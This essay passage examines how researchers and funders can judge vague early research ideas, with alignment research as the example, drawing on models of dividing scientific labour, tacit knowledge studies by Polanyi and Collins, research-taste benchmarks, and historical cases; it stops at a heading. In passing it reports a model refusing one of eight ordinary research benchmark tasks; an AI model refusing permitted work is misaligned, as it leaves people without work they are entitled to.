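The idea starts out no more promising than before, but the funder now avoids paying to develop most bad ideas. If the idea passes, the chance that it is good is 0.02/0.216, or about 9%. That is too low for anyone to rely on the idea, but it is well above the 3% at which development pays for itself. The funder can therefore reasonably pursue the idea while still thinking it is probably wrong.

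A cheap test also lets the funder consider less likely ideas, because it lowers the minimum chance an idea must have of being good from 3% to about 0.9%. People who want to give strange ideas a chance therefore have their own reason to look for early tests.

If every idea passes, good or bad, the value falls to

−0.3 + 0.02 × 100 − 3 = −1.3.

The funder has paid for a test and learned nothing. A funder who realised this beforehand would decline the idea and lose nothing, but would also give up the 1.05 it offers when it can be tested. With these figures, the test is worth its cost as long as fewer than about 56% of bad ideas pass, so it does not have to be very strict.

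Feyerabend worried that early tests also reject good ideas. If half of the good ideas fail the test, the expected value is still slightly positive, at 0.08, so a funder could defend the test. But the field would lose those ideas unless someone returned to them later with better instruments. A funder who stops paying after a failed test should therefore describe the decision as one about whether to pursue the idea, and record which assumptions might have caused the failure.

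The example also depends on numbers that nobody has for a real agenda. A supporter who says an idea might save humanity can replace 100 with a figure so large that funding looks worthwhile without any test. The same figure would justify funding every rival agenda with the same aim, so it can't help a funder with a limited budget choose among them. The funder still has to compare their costs and chances of success, and an inexpensive test is one of the few ways to improve the estimate of those chances.

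### Dividing researchers between agendas

A community can pursue several ideas at once, and the best set of projects does not always consist of those that rank highest individually. *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit* (Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer) describes a hypothetical case with two leading theories, one of which would use up the whole budget. The community might do better to fund the cheaper of the two together with a theory that nobody ranks first.

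Philip Kitcher gave this kind of reasoning a mathematical form in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He imagined chemists who could use either of two methods to find the structure of an important molecule. A method is more likely to succeed when more chemists use it, but each additional chemist usually adds less than the last. Once enough chemists are using the more promising method, the next one does more good by using the other, even if everyone agrees that it is less promising.

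Take 40 researchers and two alignment agendas that are mutually exclusive, so that at most one can succeed. If n people work on agenda A and m on agenda B, their chances of success are

A: 0.6(1 − e^(−n/10))

B: 0.2(1 − e^(−m/10)).

The figures 0.6 and 0.2 are ceilings, which the agendas would approach with unlimited staff. Since both can't succeed, the community's total chance is the sum of the two. If all 40 researchers work on A, it is 0.59. The best division is the one at which an extra person would add the same amount to either agenda:

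0.6e^(−n/10) = 0.2e^(−m/10), so n − m = 10 ln 3 ≈ 11.

With 40 people, n is about 25.5 and m about 14.5, and the total chance of success rises to 0.71. More than a third of the field should therefore work on an agenda that has at most a one-in-five chance of succeeding, and they can all do so knowing those odds.

If researchers choose the agenda they think most likely to succeed, all 40 will choose A. Kitcher suggested that ambition could spread them out. Suppose the people on a successful agenda share the credit equally. When all 40 work on A, each can expect 0.59/40, or about 0.015, of the credit, while someone who moved to B alone could expect 0.019. People keep moving until 36 are on A and four are on B, when nobody can gain by switching. The total chance of success has then risen from 0.59 to 0.65, which is about half of the possible improvement, and B still has roughly ten fewer people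 than the best split would give it.

Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), argued that giving credit only to whoever makes a discovery first suits science, because a second discovery of the same thing usually adds little. The rule makes a difference when two programmes could both succeed. Suppose their chances of success are 0.6 and 0.2, independent of each other, and each is equally likely to finish first if both succeed. Their chances of getting the credit are then 0.54 and 0.14. The weaker programme loses 30% of its expected credit and the stronger one only 10%, so the rule draws more people to the stronger programme than a system that rewarded every success would. The rule would change nothing in the example of the two agendas, because they can never both succeed.

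The best division also depends heavily on the assumed figures. If B's ceiling were 0.02 instead of 0.2, it should get only three researchers, and they would raise the total chance by about a tenth of a percentage point. The 10 in the exponents controls how quickly extra people stop being useful. If it were above about 36, all 40 people should work on A. A small field facing very large problems might therefore do better to concentrate its effort.

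### How much researchers should share

Researchers in Kitcher's and Strevens's models know each method's chances of success from the start, but in Kevin Zollman's model they have to learn them. In each round, every researcher uses the method they currently think is better, then revises their beliefs based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. Zollman reported in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) that communities in which everyone saw everyone else's results agreed sooner than less connected ones, but were more likely to agree on the worse method.

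If the better method happens to give poor results at first and everybody hears about them, everybody may drop it, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. When results spread slowly, some people keep using the method long enough to find out that it works. Zollman found that stubborn researchers can also protect a community from this mistake. But a community with both stubborn members and poor communication may never agree, so he concluded that diversity should be transient, lasting only long enough for people to learn.

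*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, tests how far this result holds by varying the model's settings. In the model, limited communication helped only in a small range of cases where learning was difficult, because the community was small, each researcher had little data, or the two methods were almost equally good. In other cases, communities that shared everything were about as accurate and reached agreement faster.

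With more data, a better method is less likely to look worse by chance. Suppose a new method works 55% of the time and the established one is known to work 50% of the time. In ten trials, the new method has a 26% chance of succeeding four times or fewer, which would make it look worse. In a thousand trials, its chance of succeeding fewer than 500 times is below 0.1%. Researchers who each have that much data will seldom have a false impression to pass on to others.

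Alignment may fall in the difficult range, since the field is small and many of its results are hard to interpret. Even so, given the critique, Zollman's model is a poor reason for researchers to withhold results. Funders can get temporary diversity more directly by paying a few people to keep working on an unpopular agenda for a fixed period, while everyone continues to publish.

### Assumptions that alignment may not meet

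All these models assume that researchers share a goal and will know when they have reached it. Kitcher's chemists can recognise a correct molecular structure, but alignment researchers disagree about what "alignment" means, and a method that works on today's AI systems may fail on more capable ones. An agenda can therefore seem to have succeeded when it hasn't. If a developer then relies on it, the extra researchers who helped produce the apparent success have done harm, which Kitcher's model doesn't account for.

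Kitcher's argument for ambition also assumes that researchers get credit for success. Where nobody can verify success, they are more likely to get credit for publications and visible results. Ambition may then lead them to the agenda with the easiest problems, which Wentworth says is already happening.

The agendas may also be complementary. Eric Drexler expects alignment to come from many components that engineers combine. If success required both agendas in the example, the overall chance of success would be the product of their chances instead of the sum, and the best division would be 20 people on each, whatever the ceilings. The models also treat researchers as interchangeable, but a mathematician who has spent years on agent foundations can't easily move to experiments on large models.

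Finally, the researchers in Zollman's model get a result in every round. Someone working on an untestable idea may get none for years, and how much information researchers share makes no difference when they have none. They then have to estimate the chances of success from their own sense of what is promising, with no trials to correct it.

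## Tacit knowledge and the judgement of experienced researchers

Researchers with no results to go on often feel that one idea is better than another without being able to say why. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, thought this feeling could be knowledge. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) recounts his argument, which began with faces. Most people can pick a familiar face out of a thousand but can't explain how. A witness can build a likeness from a police Identikit, a stock of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines, but still has to recognise the right nose and can't explain that either. Polanyi concluded that "we can know more than we can tell."

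### Seeing a problem before one can state it

Polanyi used a paradox from Plato's *Meno* to explain the role of tacit knowledge in research. The paradox is that someone who knows what they are looking for has no need to search, while someone who doesn't know would not recognise it if they found it. Polanyi answered that a scientist who sees a good problem already has a tacit sense of what would solve it. If he was right, people can often see an idea's promise before they can explain it, and a referee who counts only stated reasons ignores some of the evidence.

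Polanyi thought scientists learn this sense the way people learn a craft. In his 1958 book *Personal Knowledge*, he compared the research student to an apprentice, who watches a master at work and picks up rules that even the master may not know. Such a craft can disappear if nobody practises it for a generation.

Polanyi also thought that too much attention to the details of a skill can spoil it, as when a pianist starts to think about their fingers and falters. Chuma and colleagues built a computer memory with a similar property. It stores chains of linked records, and if it tolerates small clashes in storage, each link has a confidence between 0 and 1. Multiplying the confidences along each chain gives a score for ranking it against the others. If the memory repairs every clash, every confidence and every product becomes 1, and the ranking disappears. This shows only that a machine can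 lose information this way. In research, the greater loss probably comes when applicants who have to justify every choice drop the ones they can't justify and propose something more conventional.

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, replied that finding a solution requires nothing tacit. He considered a problem well posed if there is a test that recognises a solution and a procedure that generates candidates, guided by rules of thumb that people can state. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof works roughly like this, since a learned network proposes steps in a proof and an exact checker accepts or rejects them. Chuma and colleagues answer that what the network has learned about which steps are worth trying remains hidden in its weights, so the tacit part has only moved into the network. Researchers also can't learn from a test what to do next. In July 2026 an AI model found a counterexample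 to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which a short calculation can verify. The mathematician Terence Tao observed that people who get such results from AI often can't answer questions about them, and that fewer seminars and collaborations follow.

Simon's reply is strong wherever a test exists. Someone with a vague idea about "features" in neural networks doesn't have a test yet, and has to rely on the kind of judgement Polanyi described.

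### Copying a laser from papers

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) provides some of the best evidence that scientists rely on unwritten knowledge. Harry Collins, a sociologist, studied attempts to copy a new gas laser, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure (TEA) laser. A Canadian defence laboratory got one working early in 1968, although others had assured its staff that the principle could not work. The device remained secret for two years. When the laboratory submitted its first article in late 1969, the journal rejected it because a referee did not find it particularly interesting.

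The laser was not large, and its equipment cost between £500 and £2,000. Someone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at five North American laboratories. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, including unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had each learned from a laboratory with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff moving between them.

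Even a visit was often not enough, because the people who had working lasers did not fully understand them. One told Collins that he had four theories of how the laser worked, all contradicting one another. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A group that tried to follow the equations could not machine the electrodes to match, and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Yet lasers worked at another British laboratory, which had filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and at an American one, which had used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

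Scientists could have written down some of what the papers left out, but they kept it secret. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that scientists publish enough to show they have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Others admitted that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. An alignment researcher who says that an idea can't be put into words may also be withholding something, or may not have tried very hard to explain it.

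### Sapphire, silk and grease

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, described a skill that took about twenty years to reach the West. A crystal's quality factor, Q, measures how slowly its vibrations die away. Physicists wanted to make the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors from a high-Q material because it would add less noise. Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature. Nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 5 × 10⁷, an eighth as much, despite attempts at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow, and some Western scientists doubted the Russian results.

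In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and then a Russian whom Collins calls Checkhov spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group tried 20 ways of suspending it over three weeks but never measured a Q above about 2 × 10⁷. When they told him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said, but they still believed him. In 1999 he returned with another piece, and in mid-June, after a 90-hour week in the laboratory, they measured a Q above 10⁸. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

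To measure Q, the experimenters hang the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, set it ringing and watch the vibration die away. Energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the measured Q too low. The Glasgow group learned from watching Checkhov to use a much shorter suspension, and fine silk instead of steel piano wire. They also learned to make trial runs in a poorer vacuum, which halved the two and a half hours they had spent pumping out air before each run. The thread needed grease, but not too much. Checkhov used lard, or ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Not everyone's skin was greasy enough, and one notebook entry recorded a switch "from George-grease back to Fred-grease."

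The group's leader thought they had mainly learned patience. They used to accept a value if it stayed the same for a morning, while Checkhov would make tiny adjustments for days before he believed one.

Collins distinguishes five reasons why knowledge may stay tacit:

- An experimenter conceals a trick, or a journal has no room for it.
- The two sides pay attention to different variables, so the learner doesn't know what to ask.
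- Words can't convey something that a person could point to or demonstrate, such as how much grease is enough.
- The experimenter does something important without realising that it matters.
- The ability is like speaking one's native language, which people do without knowing how.

Collins found no knowledge of the last kind in the transfer from Moscow to Glasgow, so somebody could have noticed and at least partly described most of what the Glasgow group learned, as his own paper does. This weakens the case against asking researchers to explain themselves. A skill can stay tacit for decades simply because nobody has worked out which parts of it matter, and persistent questioning is one way to find out.

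The Glasgow group kept trying because they trusted Checkhov. They also knew that a mistake was more likely to make a reading too low than too high, because a crystal can easily lose energy unnoticed but can hardly gain it. Without such reasons, their persistence would look like credulity. Collins remarks that if a paranormal effect had failed to appear and its supporters had then blamed the choice of sample, people would have taken this almost as disproof.

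### Weber and the experimenters' regress

People copying the laser could at least tell whether they had succeeded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* quotes Collins's statement that there was never any doubt whether a laser was working. Trusting unexplained skill is much riskier when nobody knows what the right result is.

Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland looked for gravitational waves, the ripples in space and time predicted by Einstein's general theory of relativity, by measuring tiny vibrations in large aluminium bars. In 1969 he claimed to have detected about seven a day. According to Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, this was about a thousand times the rate physicists expected from Einstein's theory. Six other experiments found nothing. But Feiten, in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a summary of Collins's work, notes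 that Weber found fault with all six, and that some of Weber's critics found fault with five.

Collins named the difficulty "the experimenters' regress", and restated it in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (2018). To learn whether detectable gravitational waves reach the Earth, physicists need a good detector. Building one takes tacit skill, so they can't confirm that a detector is good by checking it against written instructions. The only reliable sign is that it gives the right result, but the right result depends on whether the waves are there. Weber and his critics could therefore each say that the other side had built bad detectors.

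Physicists whom Collins interviewed in the 1970s gave many reasons for trusting one experimenter over another, including personality, nationality, the size and prestige of the university, and a reputation for running a huge laboratory. Collins concluded that no set of scientific criteria could settle the dispute over Weber's results, and that it ended largely because one critic campaigned forcefully against Weber. Feiten objects that scientists may use non-scientific criteria even when scientific ones exist.

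Franklin argues that they did exist. Weber's critics exchanged data and programs, and analysed their own data by Weber's preferred method. They put pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them, which Weber could not do with his. Weber admitted to a programming error that had created false coincidences between his two detectors, and he had reported coincidences between data recorded four hours apart. He also suggested that a wave might release energy stored in the bar, making it more sensitive than expected. Ronald Drever and colleagues tested this by putting pulses too weak to register into their own bar, and none became detectable in two months. By 1975 physicists generally agreed that Weber's claim was unsubstantiated, though he defended it until his death in 2000.

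Collins replies that the pulses were a fair test only if they resembled gravitational waves, and Weber could have disputed that they did. He adds that he never called Weber's critics irrational. Franklin has the better argument, because a detector that misses a pulse of known strength has a fault whether or not gravitational waves exist. Physicists could therefore judge a detector without first settling their disagreement, but only because they had a plausible substitute for a wave.

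### How the 2015 detection differed

On 14 September 2015, the two detectors of the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO), in Louisiana and Washington State, recorded a signal about 7 milliseconds apart, within the 10 milliseconds that a gravitational wave could take to travel between them. *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* (Abbott et al., 2016) reported that the signal's shape matched general relativity's prediction for two merging black holes. Two independent kinds of search found the signal, one looking for predicted shapes and the other for almost any burst common to both sites.

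The scientists checked how often noise alone could produce such a match by shifting one detector's data in time, so that no wave could appear in both sets at once, and counting the coincidences that remained. They estimated that noise would produce an equally strong signal less than once in 203,000 years. They had also used lasers to test the detectors' response to simulated waves. Sensors at the sites showed that local disturbances could account for at most 6% of the signal.

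The scientists had also practised on two earlier occasions, when insiders secretly inserted a fake signal into the data and the others analysed it without knowing whether it was real. Collins still maintains that data can't settle a question without some agreement about how to interpret them, but he thinks the detection changed how physicists judge experiments, because they can now assess a detector by whether it finds the waves. In 2026 the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations' *GWTC-5.0* brought the total to 390 signals that are more likely than not to come from space. Weber's generation had no such record to check a detector against, and alignment researchers have no similar record for judging research agendas.

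### Research taste and deference

Alignment researchers call the judgement of an experienced colleague "research taste". The Alignment Forum page *Research Taste* (Raemon, patrickdward and Robertson) defines it as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah describes it as roughly the ability to choose good problems. Olah thinks taste is hard to develop because testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year. He suggests that students write down ideas and ask a mentor they respect to rate each from 1 to 10. The ratings are less reliable feedback than doing the research, but a student can get far more of them.

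Students learn from these ratings what their mentor likes. They learn something about alignment only if the mentor's judgement is good, and few alignment agendas have produced results clear enough to show whether it is. This can lead to a version of the experimenters' regress. Researchers are supposed to show good taste by picking good agendas, but the field partly judges agendas by who picked them. A well-known researcher's approval then plays the same role as a university's prestige did in the dispute over Weber.

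Olah warns that the people around a researcher strongly influence their taste, and asks readers how their own community's taste has been wrong in the past few years. In a comment Olah reproduces, the AI researcher Christian Szegedy said that most of his errors came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected, and that everybody at first dismissed most of his best work. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since people whose mentors rightly discouraged them seldom tell the story.

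### Attempts to score taste

One way to study taste is to see whether experts agree. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced researchers to judge pairs of AI safety research proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. They kept only the judgements that researchers felt strongly about, which left 92 pairs, and estimated human agreement at 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 60%, while guessing would give 50%. The researchers share something that the models mostly lack. It could be insight or only a common habit of thought, because the benchmark compares judgements with other judgements, not with research results. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a co-author distinguished taste in easy-to-verify research from taste in hard-to-verify research, and doubted that a model trained to do well on one hard-to-verify benchmark would necessarily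 do well on others.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes* (2025) tested whether 25 experts could predict which of two research ideas, such as two methods of getting past a model's safeguards, would do better on a set of benchmarks. In natural language processing, the experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. A language model trained on earlier pairs was right 64.4% of the time. The ideas came from conference papers, so the experts were not separating good ideas from hopeless ones, but the result is still a reason to be wary of relying on a confident expert to predict which method will work.

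*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the most detailed test so far of research taste, which it defines as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret results. It measures the last two. Its eight AI research tasks cover subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Human and AI participants described the experiments they wanted and drew conclusions from the results. A separate AI coder, the same one for everybody, wrote and ran the programs, so the participants' programming skill did not count. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end AI chip.

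Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's "compute multiplier" was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks and had an average multiplier of 2.3 on the other seven, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months.

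The experts were better than the models at judging whether an improvement was real or just random variation. The strongest of them began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Neither the experts nor the models did anything very original, and no component in any of the experts' final submissions or in 540 of the models' was new to the literature.

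Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring rule from two models on four of the tasks, which is closer to the position of an alignment researcher with a vague idea. Both models' multipliers fell by half or slightly more, though with so few tasks this could be chance.

Anthropic reported a similar comparison in alignment research in August 2026. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to devise methods for correcting known failures in a model's behaviour. The best methods from AI systems working as automated researchers did better, and giving those systems human ideas to start from did not help.

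These results are good evidence that outsiders can score part of research taste, and that experienced people no longer have an advantage in that part. But in both studies someone else had chosen the problem and supplied the measure of success. Neither study tested whether a person or a model can recognise a good agenda before it has results, which is the kind of taste that matters most for early ideas.

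### Tacit reasons and stated forecasts

The Glasgow group had a better reason than reputation to trust Checkhov. Their leader told Collins that when Checkhov warned them a certain change would make the result worse, they would make the change and the result would get worse. Checkhov didn't need to explain how he knew. After a slightly disappointing run, another member of the group looked at the band of grease on a crystal and judged that there had not been quite enough grease. He may have been right, but he already knew the result, so his explanation gave a listener much less reason to trust his judgement.

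Researchers can therefore leave a hunch unexplained if they state in advance what they expect to happen. This avoids the pianist's difficulty, because a pianist can predict, without thinking about their fingers, that they will get through a hard passage. It also reduces the need for deference, since anyone can check a student's forecast the same way as a famous researcher's, and a funder can ask both of them for forecasts.

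Stating forecasts may also improve the research. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment, and it became about 1.4 times as efficient. But the confidence interval includes the possibility of no improvement, and any gain could have come from the extra thinking rather than the forecasts.

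It takes many forecasts to measure someone's judgement. Suppose a researcher repeatedly predicts which of two experiments will work better, and has to reach a score that random guessing would reach only 5% of the time. A researcher who is right 75% of the time needs about 23 predictions to have an 80% chance of reaching it. One who is right 60% of the time needs about 150. Nobody chooses that many agendas in a career, so a researcher's taste in whole agendas can't be measured directly. But an agenda involves many smaller choices, and researchers can make forecasts about those. They might predict next month's experimental result, or whether two people who use a new definition of "feature" will independently pick out the same features. Repeated failure at these forecasts is a reason to doubt someone's judgement, but success doesn't prove that they are right about the agenda.

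Researchers can also say how hard something was, even if they can't say how they did it. Collins suggests that experimenters report, for example, that their first success took 165 runs over 17 months and that they now need about seven runs for a new sample. Other laboratories would then know how long to persist. An alignment group could likewise report how many definitions of its central term it has tried, and why it dropped each one. If a group can offer neither forecasts nor such a record, a funder can judge it by little except its reputation, and so has good reason to keep the first grant small.

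## What historical cases show about judging ideas early

People who want early tests, people who want to shelter new ideas and people who trust experienced judgement disagree first about a factual question, which is whether informed people at the time could tell a promising vague idea from an empty one. If they usually could, a field can judge early and lose little. Otherwise, early verdicts are close to guesses, and Feyerabend's principle of tenacity looks wiser. A fair comparison has to cover the same points for every case: what supporters claimed, what evidence or mechanism they lacked, who kept the idea going, what decided the matter, and how long that took.

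### Continental drift

In 1912 the German scientist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single land mass, then broken apart and moved through the ocean floor to their present places. He expanded the idea into a book in 1915, which most North American geologists encountered only in the 1924 English translation. Two older theories competed with his. Permanentists thought the continents and oceans had stayed where they were since the Earth first cooled. Contractionists thought the Earth was still cooling and shrinking, so that land sometimes collapsed and became ocean.

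Continental drift let Wegener explain facts that his rivals found awkward. Similar earthworms and snails lived on both sides of an ocean they could hardly have crossed. Rock layers and mountain belts on one side of the Atlantic seemed to continue on the other. Contractionists, who thought the Earth was shrinking as it cooled, explained the animals by land bridges that had since sunk. But geologists already had good evidence that continents are lighter than the material beneath them and float on it, so a land bridge could not have sunk. The discovery that radioactive rocks heat the Earth from within also made steady cooling hard to believe.

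Wegener could not identify a force strong enough to move a continent. He suggested a push away from the poles, caused by the Earth's rotation, and the tidal pull of the Sun and Moon. Both forces exist, but they are nearly a million times too weak. Before he died on an expedition to Greenland in 1930, he also tried to measure whether the island was moving, but his results were within the margin of error.

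In *Epistemic Evaluation in the Context of Pursuit and in the Argumentative Approach*, a chapter Šešelja wrote with the philosopher Erik Weber describes how the idea of continental drift survived. The American geologist Frederick Wright saw that the matching rocks could serve as a prediction, because nobody had compared the two coasts directly. In 1923 the Carnegie Institution of Washington paid for Alexander du Toit, a leading expert on South African geology, to study the east coast of South America. He found that some rock formations resembled their counterparts across the ocean more closely than they resembled much nearer ones on their own continent. He concluded that the coasts had once been at most 400 to 800 kilometres apart. In the late 1920s the British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed a better mechanism, in which radioactive heat makes the material under the crust circulate and carry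 the continents along. He called this a preliminary survey and listed the calculations it still needed. Harold Jeffreys, one of the strongest opponents of drift, admitted that Holmes's mechanism made drift physically possible, though he still thought it very unlikely.

Hardly anyone worked on continental drift in the 1940s, partly because of the war, and advocates still faced public ridicule in the 1950s. In the early 1960s, Harry Hess proposed that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges, spreads outwards and sinks at deep trenches. The continents therefore move with the crust and do not have to plough through it. Other geologists predicted that the spreading floor would carry matching magnetic stripes on either side of a ridge, and surveys found them. Most opponents accepted drift within a few years, about half a century after Wegener's first article.

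Šešelja and Weber argue that geologists in the 1920s were right not to accept continental drift but wrong to say it wasn't worth working on. They apply a version of Šešelja and Straßer's criteria for young theories and find that drift met them all, partly because it offered ways to work on its main problems. For example, Jeffreys objected that earthquake waves show that the Earth's interior is rigid. Wegener answered that a material can be rigid under a sudden shock and still flow under slow pressure over millions of years. He could not prove this, but other scientists could investigate it.

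Some geologists drew the same distinction at the time. The American geologist Chester Longwell wrote that continental drift might produce valuable results if people treated it as a working hypothesis and tested it fairly alongside others. But Bailey Willis, a prominent American geologist, called it a fairy tale in the title of a 1944 article. *The Reaction in Continental Europe to Wegener's Theory of Continental Drift* (2007) reports that opinion in Germany ranged from active acceptance to violent and emotional rejection by prominent scientists whose own published theories were at stake. A funder who consulted experts in 1925 would have heard both views. The experts' reasons would have been more useful than their verdicts, because Longwell proposed a test and those who ridiculed the idea did not.

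Šešelja and Weber's argument has two weaknesses. Šešelja and Straßer had already used continental drift to illustrate the criteria, so the theory's success is not independent evidence for the criteria. Šešelja also concedes that contractionism and permanentism, the rival theories, might have deserved pursuit too. If all three theories meet the criteria, the criteria can protect a good idea but can't help a funder choose among the three.

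In *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, the historian Pellegrini (2019) questions whether evidence alone ended the debate over drift. In a later reply to Weber and Šešelja, Pellegrini notes that some scientists denied drift even after the theory of plate tectonics appeared, while others supported it without knowing the literature. If so, the number of scientists who supported drift at any date was a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

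### Neural networks

In 1958 the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a machine that learns to sort inputs into two classes. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses one class if the total is above a threshold and the other if it isn't. After a mistake, it adjusts the weights towards the right answer. If any set of weights sorts the training examples correctly, this procedure will find one. Rosenblatt and his sponsors in the US Navy hoped for much more, and newspapers reported that later versions would walk, talk and be conscious.

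Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert examined what such machines can do in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. The simplest failure concerns "exclusive or", where the machine should answer "yes" if exactly one of two inputs is on. Write w₁ and w₂ for the weights and θ for the threshold, and let each input be 0 or 1. The machine then has to satisfy four conditions:

- both inputs off, answer "no": 0 ≤ θ
- only the first on, answer "yes": w₁ > θ
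- only the second on, answer "yes": w₂ > θ
- both on, answer "no": w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no amount of training can find weights that work. Minsky and Papert also proved more serious limits. For instance, a perceptron can't determine whether a figure is all in one piece if each of its parts receives input from only a small region of the image.

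An extra layer of units between input and output solves the problem of "exclusive or". One unit turns on when at least one input is on, another turns on when both are, and the output turns on when the first unit is on and the second is off. But researchers had no good way to train such a layer. Rosenblatt's rule compares each unit's output with the correct one, and nobody knows the correct output for a unit in the middle. Minsky and Papert suspected that adding layers would be sterile. They called this an intuitive judgement and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem. Their guess was wrong, but many readers did not distinguish it from their proofs, which were correct. The book contributed to the decline that followed, though money and researchers had already begun to move to programs that manipulate symbols.

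A few groups kept working on networks. In Japan, Kunihiko Fukushima built a many-layered network to recognise patterns. In the United States, some psychologists found networks useful as models of the mind, regardless of what computer scientists thought of them. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train the middle layers. Backpropagation uses calculus to work out how much each weight contributed to the final error. Paul Werbos had described it for networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but few people had noticed.

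Banks were using networks to read cheques by the 1990s, but other methods did as well or better on most tasks, and networks went out of fashion again. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research paid for a small programme led by Hinton. In 2012, 54 years after the perceptron, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network in the ImageNet contest, in which programs name the objects in photographs. The network's five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. They had trained it on 1.2 million labelled images using two graphics chips, and a researcher in 1969 had nothing like either.

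An informed person in 1970 could have known that neural networks lacked a way to train their middle layers, but nobody could have predicted how much data and computing power they would need once that problem was solved. Supporters therefore could not show that poor results in the 1990s were due to small machines rather than a bad idea.

For years the main obstacle to neural networks was mathematical, and for the last twelve of those years a thesis already contained the solution. The case also counts against the part of Branahl's account which holds that only an obstacle to experiment can leave a programme stagnant, because nothing seriously prevents people from forming new theories.

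Researchers now dispute a different claim, that artificial networks are good models of the brain. Critics point out that tiny changes to an image can fool a network but not a person. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, answer that such failures show which mechanisms the models still lack. Applying Lakatos's criteria, they judge the programme highly progressive. They work in it themselves, and they reached this verdict ten years after the ImageNet result. Someone who applied the same criteria to neural networks in 1975 would have found few successes.

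### Urbach's verdict on IQ research

In 1974 Peter Urbach, a philosopher working with Lakatos, used the method to judge an ongoing dispute. "Hereditarians" explained differences in average IQ between groups mainly by genes, and "environmentalists" explained them by upbringing, schooling and other conditions. Urbach concluded that the environmentalist programme was degenerating compared with its rival. In his view, its supporters answered awkward results by adding assumptions and predicted little that was new. They had not shown that ordinary changes in living conditions could shift a whole population's average by as much as the gaps in dispute. Many social scientists already favoured environmental explanations, so those explanations did not need special protection.

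In 1987 James Flynn, a political philosopher in New Zealand, published test results from fourteen countries. Average scores had risen by between 5 and 25 points in a generation. Young Dutch men gained about 20 points between 1952 and 1982. Genes can't explain this because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the higher scorers were the children or grandchildren of the lower scorers. The encyclopedia describes Urbach's paper as something of an "own goal" for Lakatos's method, because the programme that he and Lakatos had judged degenerate took the lead thirteen years later.

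Better-informed readers could have doubted the verdict in 1974. In 1948, Read Tuddenham had reported that American soldiers in the Second World War scored far higher than those in the First. Urbach compared what the two groups of theorists had predicted, but the decisive kind of evidence was already in print, and neither side had used it much. The geneticist Richard Lewontin had also explained in 1970 why a common hereditarian argument fails. If someone plants seed from one bag in two fields, one rich and one poor, the differences within each field may be entirely genetic even though the difference between the fields is entirely due to the soil.

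The reversal also has limits. Flynn showed that the environment can produce large differences between groups, but not what causes a particular gap between groups living at the same time. Environmentalists had not predicted the rise, and researchers still disagree about its causes, so it was closer to a lucky find than to a successful prediction like that of the return of Halley's comet. Lakatos's defenders can correctly add that his method always allowed a degenerating programme to recover, but this would not have helped a funder who had withdrawn support for environmental research in 1974 on Urbach's advice.

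### Ape language

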